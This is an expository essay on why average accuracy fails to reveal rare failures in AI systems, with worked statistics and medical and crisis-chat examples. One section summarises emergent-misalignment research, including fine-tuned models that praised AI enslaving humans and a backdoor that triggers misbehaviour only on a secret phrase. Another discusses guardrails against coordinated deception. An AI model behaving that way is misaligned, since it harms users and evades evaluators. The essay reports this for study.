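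Measurements on ordinary data other than average accuracy can help reveal a model's weakness on rare cases. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) used Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. A standard model was right on only 57.3% of its worst group. Kumar slightly altered the training pictures and noted which predictions flipped, on the theory that a model fits the exceptions one by one and therefore less securely. Rebalancing the training towards the pictures whose predictions flipped raised the worst group's accuracy to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the group labels were known.

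An alternative is to test the weak group directly, but a very small sample can give misleading results. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the minority groups in all but one dataset had just two examples each. Validation scores overestimated the corrected models' performance on the final test and were sometimes higher for worse training settings.

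### Why a correlation across models does not limit one model's failures

Suppose that the drug assistant sits exactly on one of these lines, so that its developer can predict next month's accuracy to the decimal place. The prediction is still an average. If $a$ is the overall accuracy and $f$ is the share of queries that belong to a rare type, then the accuracy $t$ on that type satisfies

$$t \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-a}{f}$$

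because the errors on the rare type cannot outnumber all the errors. With $a$ = 99% and $f$ = 0.1%, the right-hand side is −9, which rules out nothing. To guarantee 90% on overdose questions from the headline figure alone, the assistant would need a headline accuracy of 99.99%, measured without any sampling error.

A high $R^2$ can also make predictions look more precise than they are, because it depends on the range of models compared. The ImageNet classifiers in Recht and colleagues' study scored from 21% to 83% on the original test, and almost any sensible test would rank the 83% model above the 21% one. Buyers more often choose between close competitors, whose ranking was less stable in the study. The best model on the original photos came third on the new ones, and the fourth-best, which had scored only 0.4 points lower, came first.

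The correlation is still useful as a starting guess. Someone who knows nothing else about two assistants should generally expect the more accurate one to be better on overdose questions too, but this is a poor substitute for testing them on some overdose questions.

### Emergent misalignment in language models

Training a language model on one narrow task can change its answers to questions that seem unrelated. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws and did not mention them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of similar requests. It also began to give malicious advice and say that AI should enslave humans when asked ordinary questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions the researchers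 selected, while the original model never did. Because of that selection, 20% is not an estimate for everyday use.

The broad change did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the apparent purpose of the code mattered. *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) with other narrow training sets, including bad medical advice, and in models as small as half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few patterns in a model's internal activity, including one associated with toxic characters, largely controlled the effect. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples removed most of the bad behaviour.

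The finding that training on code changed a model's views about humanity partly supports inferring rare behaviour from common behaviour. It suggests that something general connects the model's answers on different subjects, so good conduct on a wide range of ordinary questions is probably some evidence of good conduct on unusual ones.

But testing the narrow task would not have revealed the change. A team that wanted insecure code (to train a flaw detector, say) would have seen a high score and might have stopped testing. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. The broad misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger. An evaluator who didn't know the phrase could have asked thousands of varied questions and found nothing wrong.

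### Can the same training make a system accurate and safe?

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that the right kind of training would support good performance on both ordinary and rare queries. They propose a system called Scientist AI, whose central component, the Predictor, receives a statement and some context and returns a probability that the statement is true. Training pushes these probabilities towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from some initial beliefs and the training data. Most text enters the data as "this person claimed X" rather than as X, so that the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training also never rewards a prediction for its effects in the world. In use, a guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates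 that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

The danger here is a Predictor that underestimates harm and so lets a harmful plan past the guardrail. The argument here focuses on harms that need many such underestimates to fit together across many queries. Training penalises each underestimate as a departure from the posterior. Training for accuracy therefore also discourages coordinated deception, and nothing in the training favours the particular errors that a harmful plan would need.

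To turn this into a bound, they call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail raises the odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen factor, compared with never answering. They sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. At every step of training,

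$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The dangerous share of each band is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over all the bands is too. For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous at the start, and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

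The answer depends almost entirely on whether the two quantities are small, and neither can be computed directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because coordinated errors rarely arise by chance. In their example, a chatbot's guardrail must misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They assume independence only for illustration, and the theorem doesn't require it. But real errors often have a common cause, which could make the share enormously larger.

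Bengio and colleagues argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because training contains no signal about consequences, so it could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only by accident. Emergent misalignment is a reason for some caution, since fine-tuning led models to give malicious advice that nobody had rewarded. But that fine-tuning taught the models to imitate harmful answers, which the proposed design is meant to avoid, so it isn't a counterexample. The argument also assumes that nobody has slanted the initial beliefs or data towards harm, and that the guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for such a system but have not built one. The argument doesn't cover current chatbots, because developers train them partly on people's reactions to their answers.

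Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude the most ordinary kind of tail failure, which is harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power. A single wrong answer about a Tylenol overdose can injure a child without any other error. If 1% of Predictors would make that mistake, the relevant share is 1%, not $10^{-20000}$.

Proposition 4.14, a separate result in the paper, concerns individual confident errors. With a margin $\rho$ of 0.1, an answer counts as a failure if the Predictor gives more than 95% probability to something to which the posterior gives less than 90%, or less than 5% to something to which the posterior gives more than 10%. According to the proposition, the share of such failures falls towards zero as training continues. This follows almost immediately from an assumption that the Predictor converges to the posterior on all but a vanishing share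 of queries. Both shares are of *deployment queries*, weighted by how often people ask them.

That is the same weighting as in a headline accuracy figure, and it has the same consequence. If 0.1% of deployment queries are failures and 0.1% concern overdoses, every overdose answer could be a failure. To guarantee that no more than 1% of overdose answers are failures, the overall failure rate would have to fall to 0.001%. If the assumption holds and people keep asking about overdoses at the same rate, enough training would eventually achieve this, but the proposition doesn't establish how much is needed. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some rare queries.

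A question that nobody asks in deployment has no weight, so the proposition could be true even if the Predictor were confidently wrong about that question. The safety argument does require training to give some minimum weight to questions about the specified harm, however rarely users ask them. But that minimum applies to those questions as a group, so any one of them could still receive almost no weight.

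## When is good average performance enough?

Bengio and colleagues' proposition about confident errors, like a headline accuracy figure, limits only an average. For some systems an average is all anyone needs. Nobody asks how a machine that reads postcodes on envelopes would respond to a page of sheet music. On the no-requirement reading, the developer of the drug assistant could take the same attitude to overdose questions, conceding that the answers might be terrible and declining to test them anyway. The argument runs as follows:

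- People use the system only for its main task.
- An output that nobody relies on does no harm.
- People will go on using the system in the same way.
- The developer can therefore ignore its tail behaviour.

### Testing the premises

The claim about present use is the easiest to check, because a developer can read the logs. But it only excludes queries outside the main task, and many rare queries are part of that task. For example, the drug assistant is meant to answer questions about medicines, which include questions about overdoses.

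Unused outputs can cause harm, as they did on the first flight of Ariane 5, a European rocket. On 4 June 1996 the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, after both of its inertial reference systems (the units that track its position and motion) failed simultaneously, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996). A routine for aligning the units before launch kept running after lift-off, when its results no longer meant anything, and tried to store a number too large for the 16 bits available. The resulting error stopped the units from supplying data that the rocket needed. The first item in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* is to switch that routine off after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software in flight unless the flight needs it. The routine was conventional software, but a useless output from a trained model can also do damage if another program depends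 on it or crashes because of it.

The journalist Tim Furniss reported that the same units had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches and that nobody had tested them on Ariane 5's different launch profile. So the accident also counts against the claim that use will stay the same, which is the weakest of the three. Logs and system diagrams can support the other two claims, but they can't show what people will do next year, which the developer usually doesn't control. Users may start using the system's answers to plan for unusual scenarios, deliberately look for its failures, or give it tools to act with. The claim is much safer to make about a postcode reader built into a sorting machine than about a chatbot that accepts any text.

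### The low-stakes setting

A better version of the argument allows people to rely on rare answers, as long as no small group of answers matters much. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), defined this as a *low-stakes* setting in 2021. In such a setting, people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care about average behaviour over periods much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain the system.

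Distribution shift is much less of a worry when each bad decision does little harm. If the queries change, the system may do badly for a while, but the developer keeps retraining it on the new queries and it adapts. The mistakes it makes in the meantime do little harm in total. The developer doesn't have to anticipate the difficult queries, because the system can learn from the ones that arrive.

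Christiano states the goal as a bound on how much worse the system does than an *aligned* one, which does what people intend:

$$\text{total utility lost} = O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

Here $T$ is the number of decisions, and $O$ means "at most some constant times". The most that any single decision can matter is $\rho$, the largest possible difference in expected utility between two outputs if the system behaves as intended from then on. The delay $k$ means that the developer can train the system on everything up to decision $t$ before it makes decision $t+k$. The product $\rho k$ is therefore the damage that the system could do before retraining corrects it, and the bound is useful only when $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake.

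The argument for the bound starts from the utility that each decision loses if everything afterwards goes as intended. These losses add up exactly to the total loss. If the developer can measure them, training can reduce them directly, and standard results in *online learning* (learning from a stream of decisions) imply that the total then grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. However, those results assume a *convex* loss, which has no dips where training can get stuck short of the best solution. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the bound isn't proven for them. Christiano still expected a similar bound to hold, at least relative to the best model that training can find, and thought the experiments he knew of broadly supported this.

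The bound limits the average loss much better than the total. Suppose that the hidden constant is 1 and that $k$ is 100. After a million decisions, the permitted loss is $100{,}000\rho$, or $0.1\rho$ per decision. After 100 million decisions, the permitted total is ten times larger, at $1{,}000{,}000\rho$, although the average has fallen to $0.01\rho$. That guarantee is fine if $\rho$ is the nuisance of deleting one junk email, but it is worthless if $\rho$ is a death, because the number of deaths it permits keeps growing.

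The bound also guarantees little about any rare type of query. If the drug assistant got every overdose question wrong forever, and lost the full $\rho$ each time, its average loss would be $0.001\rho$ per decision. With the same constant and delay, that loss would stay within the bound for 10 billion decisions, or more than 800 years at a million questions a month. A real system might learn far sooner, but the bound doesn't guarantee that.

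Christiano thinks low-stakes settings can still be risky. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous harm if people couldn't understand what they were doing, because things could get worse through many small steps that nobody recognised as bad. Retraining helps only if the feedback reflects the harm. Christiano sees finding a training objective that does this as the main remaining difficulty, and he defined the low-stakes setting partly to isolate it.

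Developers can also make a setting low-stakes by restricting what a system can do. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline an argument that an AI company could safely use an AI to do research. Training would reward the AI for winning debates about its own answers. The company would have to show that the AI had learned to debate well, that honest answers win, that continued training keeps the error rate low in use, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. Buhl and colleagues support the last claim by placing the AI in an offline datacentre that the company resets after each job. They also assume that every remaining error has the worst possible result, which is sensible if the AI might be choosing its errors but far too pessimistic for honest mistakes. If a handful of errors could cause a disaster, continued training would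 come too late to prevent it. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make the argument convincingly, even for the restricted setting.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that guarantees about average loss implicitly assume that catastrophe is impossible. A learner can satisfy them while making any number of mistakes, however severe, as long as the average loss tends to zero. Christiano makes this assumption explicit by requiring $\rho k$ to be small. Plaut and colleagues drop it and multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe on each decision. A system with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each decision has an excellent average, but only a 37% chance of avoiding it over 10,000 decisions.

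In one model, a learner can ask a mentor what to do, and an action that is safe in one situation is assumed to be nearly as safe in similar ones. Even then, a learner that asks less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is also simple enough to learn by standard methods, the extra risk over the whole run, compared with the mentor's own, can fall towards zero, and so can the rate of asking. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on the same rule, which is to act alone in situations close to those already asked about and ask for help elsewhere. The guarantee is only as good as the mentor, and it requires someone to be available whenever a new kind of situation comes up.

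### Conditions for relying on an average

These arguments suggest five conditions under which good average performance is enough. If failures are bounded and roughly equal in severity, expected harm is proportional to the error rate. If the test queries resemble real ones, the measured error rate applies to actual use. Feedback that arrives faster than harm accumulates keeps $k$ small, and reversible errors keep $\rho$ small. A working fallback limits the damage from queries the system can't handle. A spam filter that moves suspected junk to a separate folder meets all five conditions fairly well, while the drug assistant meets them poorly.

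| Condition | Spam filter with a junk folder | Drug-information assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, similar severity | Roughly, though a missed job offer is worse than a missed newsletter | No, since a wrong answer can waste a minute or kill a child |
| Test queries like real ones | Yes, if the test mail is recent, because spammers change their methods | Doubtful for overdoses, which few test questions cover |
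| Feedback faster than harm | Yes, users correct mistakes as they notice them | Often no, because the developer may never hear about an injury |
| Reversible errors | Yes, the message is still in the folder | Not always |
| Working fallback | Yes, the user can look in the folder | Only if the assistant recognises the emergency and the user follows its referral |

Whether a spam filter is good enough depends heavily on what happens to the messages it blocks. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, a paper on early filters, treats blocking a legitimate message as $\lambda$ times as bad as letting a spam message through. It sets $\lambda$ at 999 if the filter deletes blocked messages, and at 9 if the sender can repost them to a private address. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* tested a filter with high precision and found that it was not viable at 999 but was clearly useful at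 9 and at 1.

Suppose that 1,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages arrive, and that the filter lets 50 spam messages through and blocks one legitimate message. Its accuracy is 97.45% whatever happens to the blocked message. But its errors are as bad as letting through 51 spam messages when $\lambda$ is 1, 59 when it is 9, and 1,049 when it is 999. In the last case the filter is worse than no filter, which would let through 1,000.

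### Thin-tailed and heavy-tailed losses

In statistics, "tail" also refers to rare large *losses*, whatever kind of query causes them. Losses are *thin-tailed* if very large ones are so rare that no single loss makes up much of the total, and *heavy-tailed* if a few can account for most of it. The nuisance from a spam filter with a junk folder is thin-tailed, so last month's average is a good guide to next month's.

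With heavy tails, a long record can look reassuring because the large loss hasn't happened yet. Suppose the drug assistant makes 10,000 routine errors a month, each causing one unit of harm, and one answer in ten million causes a disaster with a million units of harm. At a million questions a month, disasters add an average of 100,000 units a month, ten times as much as the routine errors. But about 90% of months and 30% of years contain no disaster. After one of those years, the recorded average is 10,000 units a month, while the true average is 110,000.

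Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, measures how slowly such averages stabilize. He considers a *Pareto* distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, with a shape like that of wealth when 20% of people own 80% of it. He estimates that its average needs more than a billion times as many observations as a bell curve's to become equally stable. This looks too high by his own definition. With $n$ observations, the typical error of the Pareto average shrinks roughly as $1/n^{0.12}$, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a bell curve, so matching 30 observations from a bell curve would take about a million, which is still more than most developers will ever have for one kind of harm.

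The harm from one drug answer is finite, so the average harm would eventually stabilize, but people may replace the assistant long before then. If millions of users get the same wrong answer, their losses are also correlated, so the total harm varies more than it would if the losses were independent.

### Severity in air traffic control

Air traffic control is a useful test of how often severity is roughly equal in practice, because the task is narrow and the instructions are highly standardised. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, the source of the earlier comparison of two one-word errors, asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India to rate how serious different mistakes are. The team presented the work at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, on 24 October 2026, according to Voss (2026) in *AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss*.

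The controllers' ratings led to weights of 1.0 for an aircraft's callsign, altitude or runway, 0.4 for speed or radio frequency, and 0.2 for the name of the control unit. When a pilot repeated an instruction back with a critical value wrong or missing, 92.5% of the controllers called the error critical or extreme, compared with 50% when a less critical value was wrong. So severity varies a lot even within this narrow task. However, the controllers rated how serious the errors were, not how likely they were to cause an accident.

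GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, often failed to recover a complete instruction, but it wasn't especially bad at the important parts. It scored 0.737 on a conventional measure of how well it picked out the parts of an instruction, and 0.768 when the team weighted each part by its severity. The study's most prominent result is the model's drop to 0.541 on the consequence-aware measure, but this is weak evidence that its mistakes cluster in the dangerous places. The drop seems to come mostly from the measure's other rules, under which missing one critical part removes almost all the credit for the rest.

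A second task gives better evidence against relying on the average. Models judged whether pilots had correctly repeated instructions in 1,000 readbacks, and rated the seriousness of any error. Two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus, distinguished correct readbacks from incorrect ones with similar accuracy (79.4% and 77.8%). But GPT-4o-mini understated the danger in 45.9% of all readbacks, compared with 4.9% for Qwen-Plus. Anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the model that understated danger about nine times as often. The team built equal numbers of ten kinds of readback, so these rates are not estimates for real radio traffic.

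When some errors are more serious than others, a developer can give them more weight in the training loss. The team did this for Qwen3-8B, a small model, by giving more weight to the critical parts of each instruction. Compared with ordinary training on the task, this raised the model's consequence-aware score from 0.515 to 0.686. Its conventional score also rose, from 0.700 to 0.772, so in this case accounting for severity didn't reduce accuracy.

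### A fallback that works on rare cases

In *selective prediction*, a system passes a query to a person instead of answering when its confidence is low. This can prevent many failures on rare queries, but only if the system's wrong answers tend to have low confidence. On those same rare queries, the system can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues tested this on rare diseases in *One Score, Two Decisions* (August 2026). They gave models the recorded symptoms of 2,000 patients and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a freely downloadable model, put the right disease first for 40.6% of patients with less rare diseases and 4.3% of those with ultra-rare ones, which affect fewer than one person in 100,000. The average log-probability that a model gives to the words of its own answer is a common confidence signal. This signal separated right answers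 from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.79 on the less rare diseases. On the ultra-rare diseases the AUC was 0.36, which is worse than guessing, so a hospital that kept the high-likelihood answers and deferred the rest would have tended to keep the wrong ones.

Almost half of the sampled patients had an ultra-rare disease, so these diseases are not rare queries in this test. The drop in accuracy depends partly on a few well-known conditions that make up much of the less-rare group. Across the small models that Jiang and colleagues tested, accuracy on less-rare diseases was roughly nine to 25 times accuracy on ultra-rare ones when every patient counted equally, but only two to six times when every disease did. The AUC of 0.36 is based on few correct answers, though its confidence interval lies entirely below 0.5.

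The choice of signal matters a great deal. When the same model stated its confidence in words, the AUC on ultra-rare diseases was 0.905, although the stated levels were far too high. But even a perfect signal can't select correct answers that don't exist. If a model is right on a share $p$ of cases and answers only a share $c$ of them, then

$$\text{accuracy on the answered cases} \;\le\; \min\left(1, \frac{p}{c}\right)$$

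With $p$ = 4.3% and $c$ = 10%, the limit on accuracy is 43%. Larger models do better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using extended reasoning, was right on 22.4% of the ultra-rare cases it returned, so the formula no longer rules out perfect accuracy at $c$ = 10%. The formula doesn't show whether a given signal comes close to the limit. Jiang and colleagues prove that the scores alone can't show which of two common signals is better, so a developer needs rare cases with known answers. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites evidence that medical models with high diagnostic performance don't necessarily abstain when they should. It also distinguishes asking the patient for more information from handing the case to a clinician.

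The handover can also affect the person who receives the case. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, who might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. An AI estimated how likely each condition was. For one group, it withheld its wrong estimates and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's estimates were wrong or withheld.

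| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI shows its wrong estimate | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers to the clinician | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The difference in overall accuracy between no AI and a deferring AI could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing AI prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though each of them had confirmed in advance that it didn't mean this. The study used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so a real system, which has to estimate when it is wrong, would probably do worse. But clinicians may take more care with real patients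 than in an online survey.

For the drug assistant, a fallback based on the subject of the question would probably be safer than one based on the model's confidence. It could send every question about a possible overdose to a poison control line, regardless of that confidence. But a rule that looked for the word "overdose" would miss a message from a parent whose toddler had swallowed some tablets. To check for such failures, the developer would need many real overdose questions in the words that frightened people use, and the test behind the headline figure contained hardly any.

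## How rare must a failure be, and can testing show that it is?

How rare a failure must be depends on how much people use the system. The hypothetical drug assistant answers a million questions a month. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users a week, so a kind of conversation too rare to affect any headline figure can still involve many people.

### Crisis conversations at scale

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, with some overlap.

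These conversations are even rarer when counted by message instead of by user. About 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, and 0.01% show signs of psychosis or mania. A test of 10,000 random messages would contain about six such messages.

If ChatGPT responded badly to one in a thousand of the users who show signs of suicidal planning, it would respond badly to 1,200 people a week. The true share could be higher or lower. OpenAI estimates that recent changes cut undesired responses about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. It reports that the updated GPT-5 model met its standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on these subjects, up from 77%. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the remaining 9% isn't an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

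A test that sends one message at a time can also miss failures that develop over many messages. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In a later post, OpenAI still said that recognising risk that only becomes clear over time was a difficult, long-term challenge.

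Several US states have sued OpenAI over harms of this kind. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged, assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and fed people's delusions. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns. Texas (*Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, Law360) and Oregon (*Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, Campbell, 2026) have also sued.

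*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". The company also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, as *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports. That figure describes typical use, so it isn't evidence against an allegation about rare conversations. But the complaints don't establish a failure rate either, because even if the states prove every case they describe, we still won't know how many similar conversations went well.

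### A test of emergency advice

Testers can learn more about rare situations by including far more of them than would come up in ordinary use. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) did this in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They tested the *triage* advice (how urgently a person needs care) given by ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026.

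The team wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. They gave ChatGPT Health each of the 60 cases in 16 variations, for 960 responses. The variations changed the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles such as a lack of insurance. Three physicians decided the right level of urgency. The table covers the half of the cases that had a single correct level.

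| Correct advice | Cases | Responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

In 33 of the 64 emergency responses (51.6%), ChatGPT Health *under-triaged* the patient, advising a visit within 24–48 hours instead of immediate care. These 33 are only 3.4% of all 960 responses. An asthma attack scenario produced 28 of them, and a scenario of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, produced the other five. The team also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and ChatGPT Health got the urgency right in all 128 responses. Including those would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. The rate depends heavily on which emergencies the testers include,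 and this set doesn't reflect how often real users have each one.

A small change to a case could also reverse the result. One patient had suicidal thoughts and had considered taking a lot of pills. When the message described only his symptoms and history, ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 variations of the case. When the message also included normal test results, the banner appeared in none of the 16.

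The answer format also affects the measured failure rate. Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to pick one of four letters and not to ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models one variation of each of the 60 cases. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region. On the four emergency cases with the original instructions, 8 of the models' 48 responses (17%) under-triaged the patient, all on the same asthma case. When the models answered a patient-style message, the rate was 50% in their own words and 21% with a single letter.

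In all the free-text failures, the models recommended same-day care, which the four-point scale counts as less urgent than going to the emergency department now. In 60% of the free-text answers, the models also made going there conditional on something they asked the patient to check or report. Whether such an answer is a failure is partly a medical judgement, and it depends on what the patient does next. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 free-text answers and in none of 25 when it had to answer with only a letter. These results make 52% a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails people in real emergencies, though they don't show that it is safe.

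Newer models may do better. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases. If those 50 results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 2% to 19%.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose that a system passes every test. Let $p$ be its chance of failing on one randomly drawn query, and let $n$ be the number of independent tests. The chance of seeing no failures is

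$$(1-p)^n$$

To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,000 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, 1,000 tests would have had a more than 95% chance of turning up at least one failure. The true rate could be zero, so the bound doesn't mean that the rate is probably close to 0.3%.

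A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so a developer who sees one needs over 50% more tests to support the same claim.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. In a test of a million conversations, the chance that it appears at all is

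$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about 100 times in a billion. A developer would need about 30 million tests with no failures to rule out a failure this common. The table shows how many failures could still occur in a billion conversations when testing finds none.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion conversations at that rate |
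|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 333 million | 3 |

More generally, if people will have $N$ conversations with the system and the developer can accept an average of $k$ failures among them, the failure rate has to be at most $k/N$. Showing this takes about $3N/k$ tests with no failures. If $k$ is 3, the developer has to test as many conversations as people will ever have. The acceptable $k$ depends on how severe the failure is. It might be in the millions for a wrong pill colour, which a few hundred tests could be enough to show, but it would be close to zero for a child's death.

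Testing takes far fewer questions when the developer knows which queries to worry about. A random test of 10,000 questions for the drug assistant would contain about ten about overdose. If the assistant got all ten right, its failure rate on overdose questions could still be as high as 26%, or 260 wrong answers a month. (This uses the exact formula, which is more accurate than $3/n$ when $n$ is this small.) To show that the rate is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 overdose questions, all answered correctly. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 300,000 questions, so it is better to collect overdose questions directly. Direct collection doesn't work for a category that nobody has thought of.

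### When the calculation doesn't apply

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent draws from real use. If ChatGPT Health's 16 correct banners came from independent tests, they would give an upper bound of about 17% on the rate of missing banners. But the tests were variations of one case, and adding normal test results to that case raised the rate of missing banners to 100%. Repeating a case measures how consistently a system handles it, but provides little evidence about how the system handles other cases.

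The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only a share $q$, the bound rises to $3/(qn)$, so missing half the failures doubles the number of tests needed. Grading sensitive conversations is hard even for experts. Clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

False alarms are another problem, which OpenAI compares to testing for a rare disease. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and an automatic detector is right 99% of the time on both dangerous and harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 99 dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones. A small error in estimating the detector's false-alarm rate could then change the estimated number of dangerous conversations severalfold.

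### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion hours of operation (a rate below $10^{-9}$ per hour). By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one machine, or 342 years for a thousand machines running in parallel.

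Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that nobody can measure software reliability at this level. They also considered systems in which several separately written programs vote on each output. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours will rarely fail together if their failures are independent. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and showing that the failures are independent enough would take as much testing as measuring the whole system's reliability.

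Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a different calculation. Suppose that an observer starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After the program runs for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it survives another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

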